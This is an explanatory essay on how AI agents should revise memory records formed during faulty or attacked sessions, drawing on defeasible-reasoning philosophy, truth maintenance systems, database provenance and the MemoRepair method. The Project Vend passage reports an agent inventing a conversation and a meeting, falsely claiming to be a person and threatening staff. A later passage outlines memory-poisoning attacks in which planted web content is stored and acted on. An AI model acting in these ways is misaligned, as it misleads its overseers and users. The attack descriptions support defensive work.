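# How agents should treat beliefs formed during anomalous or corrupted episodes

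## Corrupted episodes and how their conclusions outlast them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as running a search or placing an order, and reading the results. Many agents now have a persistent memory, which consists of notes that remain after a session ends. If a tool breaks, an input is false, or someone plants misleading text during a session, the agent may write down conclusions that rest on the fault and rely on them weeks later, when nothing in its current input shows where they came from. What should the agent do with those conclusions once someone suspects or discovers the fault? Philosophers and logicians worked on versions of this question long before language models existed, because people also have to decide what to go on believing after a reason for a belief turns out to be bad.

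An *episode* here means a bounded stretch of an agent's activity, such as one session or task, from which the agent may keep records. A *corrupted episode* is one in which an input, a tool or the agent's own reasoning was faulty, either by accident or because of an attack.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real case in which the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

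On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to sign the original contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

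Claudius then noticed that it was 1 April. Its internal notes described a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place, in which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, though it concedes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius's instructions described its Slack messages as email.

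Claudius's note about the meeting was a false account of its own malfunction, written with the same tools it used to track the shop's balances. The story may also have helped, since the date seems to have given Claudius a way out of its confusion. Anyone cleaning up afterwards would have had to choose between deleting a record of something that never happened and leaving in place an explanation that might have been keeping the agent on track. Anthropic does not report what happened to the note. Claudius also failed to hold on to sound conclusions. After an employee questioned its discounts, it announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

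This episode of confusion shows the basic sequence: something goes wrong, the agent writes an account of it, and the account remains after the agent appears to have returned to normal. But a single episode in one experiment, with a model from early 2025, provides little evidence about how often this happens.

### How an agent's memory works

By default, an agent on Anthropic's hosted service starts each session with a fresh context, according to the company's *Using agent memory*. Its memory is a folder of text documents, which it reads and writes with ordinary file tools. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) divides the life of such a memory into five operations, while *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses six phases, including sharing between agents and rollback. To follow a faulty conclusion through the system, it is enough to know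 that the agent writes, consolidates, stores, retrieves and acts.

When an agent writes to memory, it turns part of what happened into a *record*, a single entry. It can lose the source of a claim at this step. "The sensor read 40 degrees" and "the room is at 40 degrees" take up about the same space, but a later reader can tell what to check only from the first. The agent can also make a claim sound more certain. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark called PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and the experimenters test the agent in a fresh one. The agents' notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and when the experimenters edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

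*Consolidation* is the step in which a model rewrites raw experience into shorter, lasting records. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents one current version, which is a research preview. A model reads an existing memory store and up to 100 session transcripts, then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding new insights. The old store stays unchanged, so an operator can review the result and discard it. Preferring the latest value makes sense for facts that change, such as an address, but it could do harm after a corrupted episode. A false reading from Tuesday could replace a true one from Monday because it is newer, unless the model noticed that something was wrong with it.

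ChatGPT's memory also relies on a background process that draws on many conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that this process now revises entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, once the trip ends, a note that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. The second note is a *derived record*, meaning one the system produced from other records or inputs. If the user cancelled the trip but never told ChatGPT, the new note could be false, and its wording would not show that a model had inferred it.

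Storage covers indexing, compressing, merging and eventually discarding records. Lin and colleagues warn that when a system distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may get priority in later searches and seem more authoritative than the original entry did. *Provenance*, a stored account of the inputs and records each record came from, would help at this stage. Some products keep coarse provenance. For example, the audit log in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* ties each memory to an agent and a session. Tying each memory to the specific tool reading behind it would be a further step.

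In retrieval, a search by similarity of meaning, by keyword or by links between entries selects records and places them in the model's context, where they shape the agent's plans and its use of tools. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false record can cause an agent to place an order without giving it a good reason to. A log of everything the agent read before acting therefore shows what influenced the action, but someone still has to work out which items justified it.

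### Where corruption comes from

An agent can reason well from a wrong input and still record something false, as when a customer misremembers a price or a supplier sends last year's catalogue. A tool error tends to affect more, since a single fault can cast doubt on every reading the tool gave over some period, including the correct ones. If someone can date the fault, listing the suspect readings may be fairly easy, but listing the conclusions the agent drew from them is harder.

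In *memory poisoning*, an attacker deliberately plants content so that an agent stores it and acts on it later. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software security organisation OWASP, gives the example of MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. It allowed a routine developer workflow to turn into a persistent injection of instructions. The attacker doesn't need direct contact with the agent. Lin and colleagues describe a chain in which an agent reads a manipulated web page while browsing, summarises it into memory, and retrieves the entry days or weeks later during another task. An attacker can also word the text so that the agent is likely to save it and later searches are likely to find it.

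The remaining source is the agent's own reasoning. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Consolidation can go wrong less visibly. Lin and colleagues cite a benchmark, MemForm, in which agents could behave differently depending on which experiences they retained and the order in which they consolidated them, even though each experience was valid on its own.

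These sources of corruption call for different handling because they damage different things. After a tool error, the agent's judgement is presumably as good as it was before, so the agent can help sort its own notes. After a planted instruction, the people in charge have to check whether other notes from the same episode also serve the attacker. When the reasoning itself failed, the agent may give an unreliable account of what happened. Claudius, for example, explained its confusion by citing a meeting that never took place.

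### Before and after the fault is known

Nobody knows about the fault during the episode, so the agent can only follow a general policy about what to write down, how firmly to word it, whether to record where the information came from, and whether to save a copy of its memory first. The drawbacks of that policy apply every day, including days when nothing is broken.

Once someone reports the fault, the agent can be selective because it knows something about what failed and when. But by then it may have consolidated the records, acted on them or shared them with other agents. Lin and colleagues similarly separate prevention and containment from recovery. The later decision also depends heavily on the earlier one. An agent that recorded no provenance will struggle to trace what came from the broken tool, and an agent that saved no copy has nothing to restore.

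In practice, there is often a period when a reading looks odd or two sources disagree, but nobody has confirmed a problem. A policy that applies only after a confirmed report gives the agent no guidance during that period.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Reasoning is *defeasible* when its premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can remove that support. Most conclusions an agent draws from tools and messages are defeasible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued in the 1950s and 1960s that sensory appearances give good but defeasible reasons for beliefs about the physical world. John Pollock developed the idea into a theory of what can defeat such reasons.

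Suppose that P is a defeasible reason to believe Q. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) calls a reason to deny Q a *rebutting defeater*. An *undercutting defeater* is instead a reason to doubt the connection between P and Q, that is, to doubt that P would be true only if Q were. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is a reason to think that it is red. Then the observer learns that red lights are shining on it and that such lights can make things look red when they are not. This makes it unreasonable to conclude from the object's appearance that it is red, but it gives the observer no reason to think that the object is some other colour.

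Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* describes a case closer to a broken instrument. A pollster surveys 1,000 Texas voters at random, finds that 87% say they will vote Republican, and concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will. The pollster then comes to believe that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. This belief is not evidence about the true figure for Texas, but it means the poll no longer gives any reason to believe one figure over another.

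Likewise, a report that a tool was broken normally removes the reason for believing what the tool showed and leaves the underlying question where it stood before the reading. But if the tool had been reversing its answers, showing full shelves as empty and empty ones as full, news of the fault would be evidence for the opposite of each reading. A report that includes the correct figure would also be evidence about the underlying question. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, notes that one defeater can in principle both remove the support for a belief and provide evidence against it, and that defeat can be partial, reducing the support without removing it.

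A software system that checks its memory for contradictions can catch a rebutting defeater, because the defeater and the belief it rebuts cannot both be true. But that check alone will miss that "the stock tool was faulty" undermines the belief "the supplier is out of stock", because both claims can be true.

Pollock also gives a rule for how defeat spreads from one inference to those that depend on it. He represents a reasoner's arguments as a graph in which each node is a step of inference. In his first version of the rule, a node is defeated if an undefeated node defeats it, or if the reasoner inferred it from a defeated node. He later complicates the rule to deal with arguments that defeat one another. When two arguments lead to the same conclusion, he gives the conclusion a separate node for each argument, so one node can be defeated without the other.

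Philosophers disagree about whether undercutting also requires a belief about where one's belief came from. Sturgeon holds that it does. In McGrath's version of Sturgeon's example, a milk taster thinks she judges milk by taste but actually goes entirely by smell. She concludes that a batch is fine, then receives misleading information that she is hallucinating a smell. On Sturgeon's view, her conclusion remains justified because she does not think it rests on smell. McGrath replies that Sturgeon has identified a separate kind of defeat, and that Pollock's account is roughly right for beliefs inferred from other beliefs. But McGrath concedes that it faces problems with beliefs that do not come from inference.

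An agent whose notes omit their sources is in much the same position as the taster. It can read the report about the tool but has no way to connect it to a note about stock that lists no source. The agent will probably keep using the note, whether or not a philosopher would say it has lost its justification.

### The purchasing agent

In a hypothetical example, an agent buys supplies for a laboratory from two companies, Arden and Birch. On Tuesday its stock tool returns wrong data and nobody notices. By the end of the session, the agent has written five notes and placed one order.

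| | Note or action | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "Arden is out of stock" | The stock tool |
| (b) | "Order from Birch from now on" | An inference from (a) |
| (c) | "Birch delivers in two days" | An email |
| (d) | "Don't ask the user about orders under 500 euros" | The user's stated wish |
| (e) | "Arden is ending its reagent line" | The stock tool and, independently, a notice from Arden |
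| (f) | An order with Birch | The agent's reliance on (a) and (b) |

On Thursday, someone reports that the tool returned wrong data on Tuesday, but doesn't say which readings were wrong or what they should have been.

The report undercuts (a), so the agent no longer has a reason to believe either that Arden had stock or that it didn't. By Pollock's rule, (b) is defeated too, as part of the *cascade*, the set of records that derive, directly or through others, from a faulty one. (b) is also more troublesome, because it is a standing rule and will keep producing orders. It was a poor inference to begin with, since a supplier that has run out on Tuesday may have restocked by Friday.

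Notes (c) and (d) come from the same episode but don't depend on the tool. An agent that discards everything from Tuesday would lose both, and the user would have to repeat a request the agent had already understood. With a different kind of corruption, though, (d) should be rechecked, because an attacker might want to plant an instruction to spend money without asking.

Note (e) has lost one of its two supports. Arden's notice still supports it, but the agent can only see this if it recorded both sources. The order (f) has already been placed, and no change to memory will cancel it. Lin and colleagues likewise treat external effects that an agent has already committed as needing separate handling. The agent still needs to know that the order exists, whatever it does with its notes.

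All of this assumes that Tuesday's notes still exist unchanged on Thursday. A consolidation run on Wednesday night might have merged (a) and (b) into a single line naming Birch as the preferred supplier, without mentioning stock or a tool. If the developer had instead used Tuesday's session to train the model, there might be no separate record to find.

The agent has broadly five options. It can *withdraw* every record that depended on the faulty readings, that is, stop using them whether or not it deletes them. This removes (a) and (b) and leaves (e) resting on Arden's notice. It can keep every record that nothing contradicts, in which case it will believe even (a) until it learns that Arden has stock. It can lower its confidence in the doubtful records and give them less weight in later decisions. It can *quarantine* new conclusions from the start, leaving (a) and (b) unused until it has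 checked them against another source. Or it can do a *rollback*, restoring the copy of its memory saved before Tuesday's session and losing (c) and (d) along with the rest.

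## The case for withdrawing everything that rested on the bad input

The argument for withdrawal is that an agent should give up a conclusion once it no longer has reasons for it. The purchasing agent's rule to order from Birch rested only on the stock tool. Once someone reports the fault, the agent has no more reason to prefer Birch than it had on Monday, so it should drop the rule. Philosophers call this a foundations view of belief, because it makes each belief depend on the agent's current reasons for it.

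A second laboratory's agent received the same emails and notices on Tuesday but had no stock tool. By Thursday, neither agent has any usable evidence about whether Arden had stock. The second agent has no standing rule about Birch and would be wrong to adopt one. If the first agent keeps its rule, the only reason for the difference is a reading that everyone now agrees to ignore.

Another problem with waiting for a contradiction is that it may never arrive. An agent that always orders from Birch has little reason to look at Arden's catalogue. Withdrawing the rule, on the other hand, often takes little work. With the tool repaired, the agent can check Arden's stock in one query, and if Birch really is the better choice, it can write the rule again with a better reason. This argument is weaker for conclusions that took a lot of work to reach, such as the result of a week of experiments.

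To follow this policy, an agent has to know what each of its notes rested on. In the 1970s, computer scientists began building systems to record such dependencies.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, works alongside a separate program, the problem solver, which contains the knowledge about the subject and draws the inferences. The problem solver passes each inference to the truth maintenance system, which keeps track of what to believe given all the inferences so far. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) sketches how it does this.

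The system creates a *node* for each statement and labels the node *in* if it currently believes the statement and *out* if it does not. A statement can be *out* without the system believing it is false. If "Arden is out of stock" is labeled *out*, the system doesn't believe that Arden lacks stock, but it doesn't necessarily believe that Arden has any. An undercutting defeater has the same effect.

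A *justification* records one inference. It has an in-list and an out-list, and is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. A node is in when it has at least one valid justification. The out-list lets the system represent "believe this unless that turns up". For the purchasing agent, the justification for (a), "Arden is out of stock", would have "the tool showed Arden as out of stock" on its in-list and "the stock tool was faulty on Tuesday" on its out-list.

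On Tuesday nobody has reported a fault, so the node for the fault has no justification and is out. The tool did show Arden as out of stock, so (a) is in. Note (b), the rule to order from Birch, has (a) on its in-list, so it is in too. Note (e), that Arden is ending its reagent line, has two justifications, one from the tool and one from Arden's notice. On Thursday the report arrives, and relabelling goes as follows:

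1. The report gives the fault node a justification, so the system changes that node from out to in.
2. The justification for (a) required the fault node to be out. It is no longer valid, and (a) has no other, so (a) goes out.
3. The justification for (b) required (a) to be in, so (b) goes out as well.
4. Note (e) loses its justification from the tool, but the one from Arden's notice still holds, so (e) stays in.
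5. Notes (c) and (d), about Birch's delivery time and the user's wish, have no justification that mentions the fault or anything that changed, so the system leaves them alone.

The node for "the tool showed Arden as out of stock" also stays in, because the tool did show that. Only the inference from the display to Arden's actual stock has failed. An agent that stores the reading and the conclusion separately can withdraw the conclusion and still remember what happened on Tuesday, which helps if someone later investigates the fault.

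Relabelling doesn't delete anything. Suppose that on Friday the engineers find that they misread the log and that the tool didn't fail until Wednesday. The fault node goes out again, the old justifications become valid again, and (a) and (b) return without the problem solver repeating any of its work. So a system that keeps its justifications can withdraw records early, since a false alarm does little lasting damage.

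The records also help when the agent has to find the fault itself. If the agent holds two contradictory beliefs, the system traces their justifications back to the assumptions that produced the conflict, a procedure called *dependency-directed backtracking*. The simpler alternative, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice first, even if it had nothing to do with the conflict. De Kleer compares such methods on an artificial puzzle with three yes-or-no choices and some demanding calculations. Trying every combination takes 24 calculations, while chronological backtracking takes 14, eight of which could have been avoided by tracking dependencies.

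But the system does not check whether an inference is any good. It treats each statement as an opaque symbol and records only which symbols the problem solver derived from which. If (b) had rested on a sound reading of Tuesday's stock, it would have stayed in, even though the inference was poor. Doyle's method guarantees that a conclusion is withdrawn when its recorded reasons are, but the quality of those reasons depends on the problem solver.

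### Storing the assumptions behind each belief

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To show what would follow if the tool were faulty, it has to adopt that assumption and relabel its beliefs. De Kleer found this too restrictive for his work on diagnosing electronic circuits. One of his earlier programs predicted the voltages in a circuit by assuming that each component worked. If a prediction disagreed with a measurement, at least one of the components it depended on was broken. A program like that has to compare several incompatible assumptions at once.

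His assumption-based version therefore gives each statement a *label*, which lists the sets of assumptions under which the statement holds. Let T be the assumption that the stock tool worked on Tuesday, N that Arden's notice is genuine, and M that the email about Birch's delivery time is accurate. Then (a) and (b) both have the label {T}. The label of note (e) has two sets, {T} and {N}, because either source is enough to support it.

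Suppose the agent had also written a note (g), "Buy reagents from Birch and allow two days", which it inferred from (e) and (c) together. To compute the label of (g), the system merges each set in the label of (e) with each set in the label of (c), which gives {T, M} and {N, M}. It then discards any set that contains a smaller one on the list, because the extra assumptions add nothing, and any set it knows to be contradictory.

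The agent can rely on a note if it still accepts every assumption in at least one of the note's sets. On Thursday it accepts N and M but not T, so it can rely on notes (e) and (g) but not on (a) and (b), and it doesn't need to relabel any of them.

This is especially useful when a reading looks odd but nobody has confirmed a problem. The agent can leave its memory unchanged and ask what it would still believe without T, and what it would believe if the email were also wrong. It might then place only the orders that make sense either way. Recording T as false is a bigger step. De Kleer warns that reversing such an entry can affect the label of every node, because the system has to restore all the combinations it had ruled out.

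Making an inference easy to retract takes preparation. In de Kleer's system, the problem solver attaches an extra assumption to each such inference at the start, then contradicts that assumption if the inference turns out to be bad. He calls removing an inference without such an assumption inherently inefficient in every system of this kind. The agent's designers therefore have to guess in advance which things might fail and how finely to divide them. If every tool reading depended on a single assumption that "the tools work", contradicting it would retract every tool reading the agent ever stored. With one assumption per tool per day, the agent can retract Tuesday's stock readings alone, though it would still lose Tuesday morning's good readings if the fault only began at noon.

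Another concern is that n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible combinations. De Kleer nevertheless considers the method practical with a thousand assumptions, because the system stores only the smallest sets that support each statement and usually finds contradictions among small groups of assumptions. It would have to check every combination only in contrived cases.

After 1985, researchers turned from these systems to a theory of belief revision by minimal change. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, argue that the field has probably overlooked lessons from the older programs. Their designers cared about how much computation the programs used and about updating beliefs one step at a time, whereas the operations in the later theory generally take too much computation to carry out exactly on a large scale.

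### Provenance as arithmetic

Database researchers developed a similar structure while working on a different problem. A database answers a query by combining rows from its tables, and people who rely on the answer may want to know which rows it came from. The simplest form of provenance is a list of those rows, but Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) show in *Provenance Semirings* why a list is not enough.

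In their example, a query runs on a table with three rows, named p, r and s. Two rows in the result have the same list of contributors, r and s, but the query can produce the first from s alone and the second from r alone. If someone stops trusting r, the first row should stay and the second should go, but the list doesn't show which is which.

Their solution is to record how the rows contributed as a small algebraic expression. The database multiplies the symbols of two inputs when a result needs both, and adds them when either is enough. The first result in the example has the expression 2s² + rs, because the query can produce it in two ways that use s twice and one way that uses r and s. The second has 2r² + rs. When r is set to 0, the first becomes 2s² and survives, while the second becomes 0.

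A *semiring* is a set of values that one can add and multiply under most of the usual rules of arithmetic, but not necessarily subtract or divide. Green and colleagues prove that the standard identities for combining tables hold only if the annotations on the rows form a semiring in which the order of multiplication makes no difference.

In the purchasing example, let t be the tool reading, n Arden's notice, m the email and u the user's stated wish.

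| Note | Provenance | With t set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "Arden is out of stock" | t | 0 |
| (b) "Order from Birch from now on" | t | 0 |
| (c) "Birch delivers in two days" | m | m |
| (d) "Don't ask the user about orders under 500 euros" | u | u |
| (e) "Arden is ending its reagent line" | t + n | n |
| (g) "Buy reagents from Birch and allow two days" | (t + n)m | nm |

Setting t to 0 removes (a) and (b) and keeps (e) and (g), the same outcome as with de Kleer's labels. His two sets for (g), {T, M} and {N, M}, correspond to the two terms of tm + nm.

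The agent can also use the expressions to count the separate ways in which it reached each note. Setting every symbol to 1 and adding up gives one for (b) and two for (e). The agent could do this before anything goes wrong to find important notes that depend on a single source. Green and colleagues prove that substituting values into a stored expression gives the same result as running the original query on inputs that carry those values. For a database, then, setting t to 0 has the same effect as repeating the work without the bad reading, with much less work. Green and colleagues list this as one of their purposes in slides from the same year. They were working on a system for sharing data between organisations that would pass deletions on to derived data and let each participant set conditions on whom to trust.

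The proofs cover queries that only combine and select rows, not conclusions that depend on something being absent, such as "Arden hasn't replied, so the order didn't go through". Doyle's out-lists can represent those. The more serious difficulty for agents is that a database can record exactly which operation it performed, but a language model that reads a tool result and a notice and then writes (e) doesn't automatically record whether (e) depends on both. If the agent recorded tn when it should have recorded t + n, it would throw away a note that still had good support. If it made the opposite mistake, it would keep a note that had lost part of the support it needed.

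### Records that support each other

A rule to keep a record as long as something supports it can go wrong when records support one another in a circle. Suppose a consolidation run on Tuesday night reads (b), the rule to order from Birch, and writes a new note (h), "Birch is the preferred supplier". On Wednesday night, another run detects that (b) and (h) agree and adds (h) as a further reason for (b). By Thursday, (b) has two recorded supports, the tool reading and (h), while (b) supports (h).

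When the agent withdraws the tool reading, (b) and (h) still cite each other. If the agent checks each note in turn and asks whether one of its reasons is still in memory, both pass, even though nothing outside the pair supports either. In symbols, b = t + h and h = b. Setting t to 0 gives b = h and h = b, which hold whether both notes are in or both are out.

Doyle's system avoids this by requiring *well-founded* support, which means that the believed nodes can be arranged in an order where each has a valid justification that uses only earlier nodes. No such order can include both (b) and (h), because neither can come before the other. The drawback, as de Kleer points out, is that finding well-founded support requires looking at the whole network of justifications rather than one node at a time.

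The problem doesn't arise in de Kleer's own system. A label contains only assumptions, so two notes that cite only each other both have empty labels. If one later gains real support, the system copies its assumptions to the other note's label and back again, then stops because the returning set adds nothing new.

Green and colleagues also handle circular derivations by taking the smallest solution of the equations. They find it by setting every derived record to 0 and applying the equations repeatedly until nothing changes. If t is 1, the first round gives b = 1 and the second gives h = 1, so both notes are included. If t is 0, b and h stay at 0.

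Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, give two procedures for a closely related task. A database often stores the result of a query, called a materialised view, to avoid recomputing it each time. When the underlying tables change, the database has to update the stored result, and working out the changes often takes less computation than running the query again. One procedure counts the different ways of deriving each row and removes the row when the count reaches zero. This fails when the derivations form a circle. Note (b) loses one of its two supports but keeps the one from (h), so its count doesn't reach zero and it isn't removed.

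For views with circular definitions, *Maintaining Views Incrementally* gives a second procedure, called *delete and rederive*. It first deletes more than necessary, then restores whatever can still be derived from what is left. For the purchasing agent, the first step removes every note that traces back to the tool reading, namely (a), (b), (e), (g) and (h). The agent then rederives (e) from Arden's notice, and (g) from (e) and the email. It can no longer derive either (b) or (h) without the other, so both stay deleted.

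The drawback is that the agent temporarily loses (e), which had good support all along. The advantage is that the agent only needs to know which notes the bad reading reached, without working out beforehand which of them have enough other support. That makes the procedure attractive for agents whose records show what went into a note but not how the inputs combined.

### MemoRepair

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two-step approach to the memory of language model agents. It addresses records derived from a source that has since been deleted, corrected, or made obsolete by a change to an outside service. For example, a summary may still include a preference that the user has deleted, and a stored copy may still contain the old version of a tool response that someone has corrected.

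MemoRepair represents the agent's memory as a graph whose nodes are lasting items such as plain records, stored tool outputs, summaries and learned skills. An *influence edge* runs from one item to another if the agent used the first as support when it produced the second. The graph may also contain edges between items with similar meanings, which help with searching, but MemoRepair does not use these to determine what a fault affects. Otherwise, a note about Birch's opening hours might be treated as suspect merely because it mentions Birch.

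When someone reports a bad item, the cascade is that item and everything reachable from it along influence edges. Zhao and colleagues write this as C(F) = Reach(F; E^inf), where F is the set of bad items and E^inf is the set of influence edges. For Tuesday's tool readings, the cascade contains (a), (b), (e), (g) and (h). MemoRepair withdraws the whole cascade at once, before trying to repair anything.

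The sequence matters because repair takes time and the agent may keep working meanwhile. When Zhao and colleagues tested repair without the initial withdrawal, it took about half as long, but the agent could read every affected item until the repair finished. An agent that places an order every few minutes could do a lot of damage in that time. If everything is withdrawn first, though, the agent has to manage without (e) and (g) until the repair is done.

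Next, MemoRepair decides how to replace each withdrawn item. It has everything outside the cascade to work with, plus the corrected versions if the report supplied any. If an item came from a fixed calculation, such as a total, the system runs the calculation again. For a summary or a written procedure, it has a model write a new version from the surviving material, provided there is enough of it. It removes items that it has no way to rebuild. (Skills stored as model weights need separate treatment.)

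Rewriting can save information that would be lost using provenance expressions alone. Suppose consolidation had merged (b) and (c) into one line, "Birch is the preferred supplier and delivers in two days". The line depends on both the tool and the email, so its expression is tm, and setting t to 0 removes all of it. MemoRepair also withdraws the line, but it can then write a shorter one from the email alone, "Birch delivers in two days". This works only if the email or the original note (c) is still in storage.

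The difference is reversed for note (e). De Kleer's system would keep the note without interruption because Arden's notice supports it. MemoRepair withdraws the note and rewrites it from the notice, since an influence edge records only that the tool reading went into the note. This is slower but may be safer with free text. If the tool had also supplied an end date for the reagent line, the old wording of (e) might contain that date, while a version rewritten from the notice alone would not.

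### Choosing what to rebuild

Rebuilding takes model calls and computing time, and some items may not be worth it. MemoRepair gives each candidate a value w for having it back and a cost c for rebuilding it. It chooses the set of candidates with the largest total of w − λc, where the operator sets λ to control how much cost matters. If it chooses a candidate, it must also choose every withdrawn item needed to rebuild it.

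That condition makes the choice harder, because the system can't judge each note separately. Suppose λ is 0.3, the value Zhao and colleagues use in their main experiments. Note (e) has a value of 2 and a cost of 10, because someone has to find and reread Arden's notice. Its net value is 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1, so it isn't worth rebuilding on its own. Note (g) has a value of 5 and a cost of 5, for a net value of 3.5, but the agent needs (e) to rebuild it. Together the two have a net value of 2.5, so the system should rebuild both.

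With hundreds of connected items, nobody could check every combination. Zhao and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to *minimum cut*, a standard problem that computers can solve exactly and efficiently. The problem can be pictured as a network of pipes between a source and a drain. A pipe runs from the source to each item with a positive net value, and from each item with a negative net value to the drain. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to the size of the item's net value. Pipes that cannot be cut run from every item to each withdrawn item it needs. The goal is to stop the flow from source to drain by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity.

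In the example, water flows from the source to (g), then to (e), then to the drain. Cutting the first pipe removes 3.5 units of capacity and represents giving up (g). Cutting the last pipe removes 1 unit and represents accepting the loss on (e). The second cut is smaller and leaves (g) and (e) connected to the source, so MemoRepair should rebuild them.

MemoRepair then rebuilds the chosen items in order, starting with those that others depend on. It checks each new version before letting the agent use it. If a version fails, that item and everything that depends on it stay withdrawn. Items that depend on each other, such as (b) and (h), cannot be ordered this way, so MemoRepair never rebuilds them from one another.

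Zhao and colleagues found that 88.6% of faulty versions passed when they tested only whether a new version had the right format, and 29.8% passed when they tested only whether it still worked on earlier tasks. None passed the full set of checks. They acknowledge that a version that passes could still be wrong in a later situation the checks don't cover.

### What happened in the tests

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on records from two existing benchmarks. ToolBench, in which a model completes tasks by calling outside services, provides stored outputs and procedures. MemoryArena has longer sequences of activity and includes user preferences and records of past events. In both, the researchers deleted items, corrected them, or simulated a "migration", their term for a change to an outside service.

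They first looked at six existing memory systems, Mem0, Zep, MemR³, A-MEM, O-Mem and TierMem, each using its normal methods for updating and searching. The table gives the results after deletions, which are closest to the purchasing case because Thursday's report did not include the correct readings. "Still readable" is the share of the cascade the agent could still retrieve, and "used" is the share of later actions that drew on invalid information.

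| System | ToolBench: still readable | ToolBench: used | MemoryArena: still readable | MemoryArena: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 69.8% | 92.4% | 73.9% | 93.2% |
| A-MEM | 72.1% | 92.7% | 75.4% | 93.6% |
| Mem0 | 74.6% | 93.8% | 78.6% | 94.8% |
| MemR³ | 85.2% | 98.6% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| TierMem | 88.4% | 99.2% | 89.2% | 99.3% |
| O-Mem | 88.7% | 99.4% | 89.6% | 99.5% |
| MemoRepair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

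The existing systems did even worse after corrections and migrations, leaving up to 94.3% of the cascade readable. The results suggest that deleting a bad item from an ordinary memory system leaves most of what came from it in use. They don't mean that nine in ten of all an agent's actions after a fault will be wrong, since doing nothing scores 100% on both measures and the test therefore presumably covers only actions that would have touched the affected material. TierMem, which its designers describe as aware of provenance, was among the weakest systems, so tracking sources probably does little good unless the system also acts on that information.

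The zeros for MemoRepair are a different kind of result. Zhao and colleagues gave it a complete record of influence, so the cascade it withdraws includes every affected item, and none can remain readable. As they say, the zeros follow from how the method works, and withdrawing the cascade without repairing anything also scores zero. The experiment was needed to find out how much MemoRepair could restore and how much work that would take.

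For comparison, Zhao and colleagues also ran an exhaustive version that tries to rebuild everything it can. The shares below are of the items MemoRepair considered for rebuilding, which exclude those it had already marked for removal. The last column gives MemoRepair's cost as a fraction of the exhaustive version's.

| Benchmark and event | Exhaustive repair: share restored | MemoRepair: share restored | MemoRepair: relative cost |
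|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, migration | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, migration | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

MemoRepair restores nearly as much as the exhaustive version at roughly two thirds of the cost, partly because it uses a minimum cut. After deletions on ToolBench, a simpler method that picks items by their ratio of value to cost restored 20.3%, less than MemoRepair, at a higher relative cost of 0.72.

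But both versions leave most of the withdrawn material out of use. After deletions on MemoryArena, about 95% of the candidates were never restored, mainly because they could not be rebuilt without the deleted item. By the argument for withdrawal, this is the right outcome, since those items had no other support. Still, an agent will probably lose much of its memory after a fault, including conclusions that happened to be true. The much better figures for corrections suggest that it is worth finding out, where possible, what the tool should have returned, as well as reporting that its output was wrong.

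Zhao and colleagues also report a task score, on which withdrawal does better than leaving the memory alone and MemoRepair does better still. After deletions on ToolBench, the score fell by 2.78 points with the memory left alone, 1.96 with withdrawal and 1.60 with MemoRepair. They calculated the score from which items each task used and whether those items were stale or lacked a repaired version, not from how many tasks an agent completed. The formula penalises an untouched memory on both grounds and a withdrawn one only for the missing repair, so it favours withdrawal by design. They did not test whether agents work better after such a clean-up.

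Withdrawal also depends on a complete record of influence. When Zhao and colleagues removed 0.5% of the influence edges at random, 8.6% of the affected items stayed readable. Removing 1% left 17.7% readable, and removing 5% left 61.8%, close to the result for Zep with no repair procedure. Small gaps have large effects because one missing edge can cut off everything further along. For example, if the agent never recorded that (b) came from (a), withdrawing (a) leaves the rule about Birch in place, along with (h) and whatever else the agent later builds on it.

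## The case for keeping beliefs until something contradicts them

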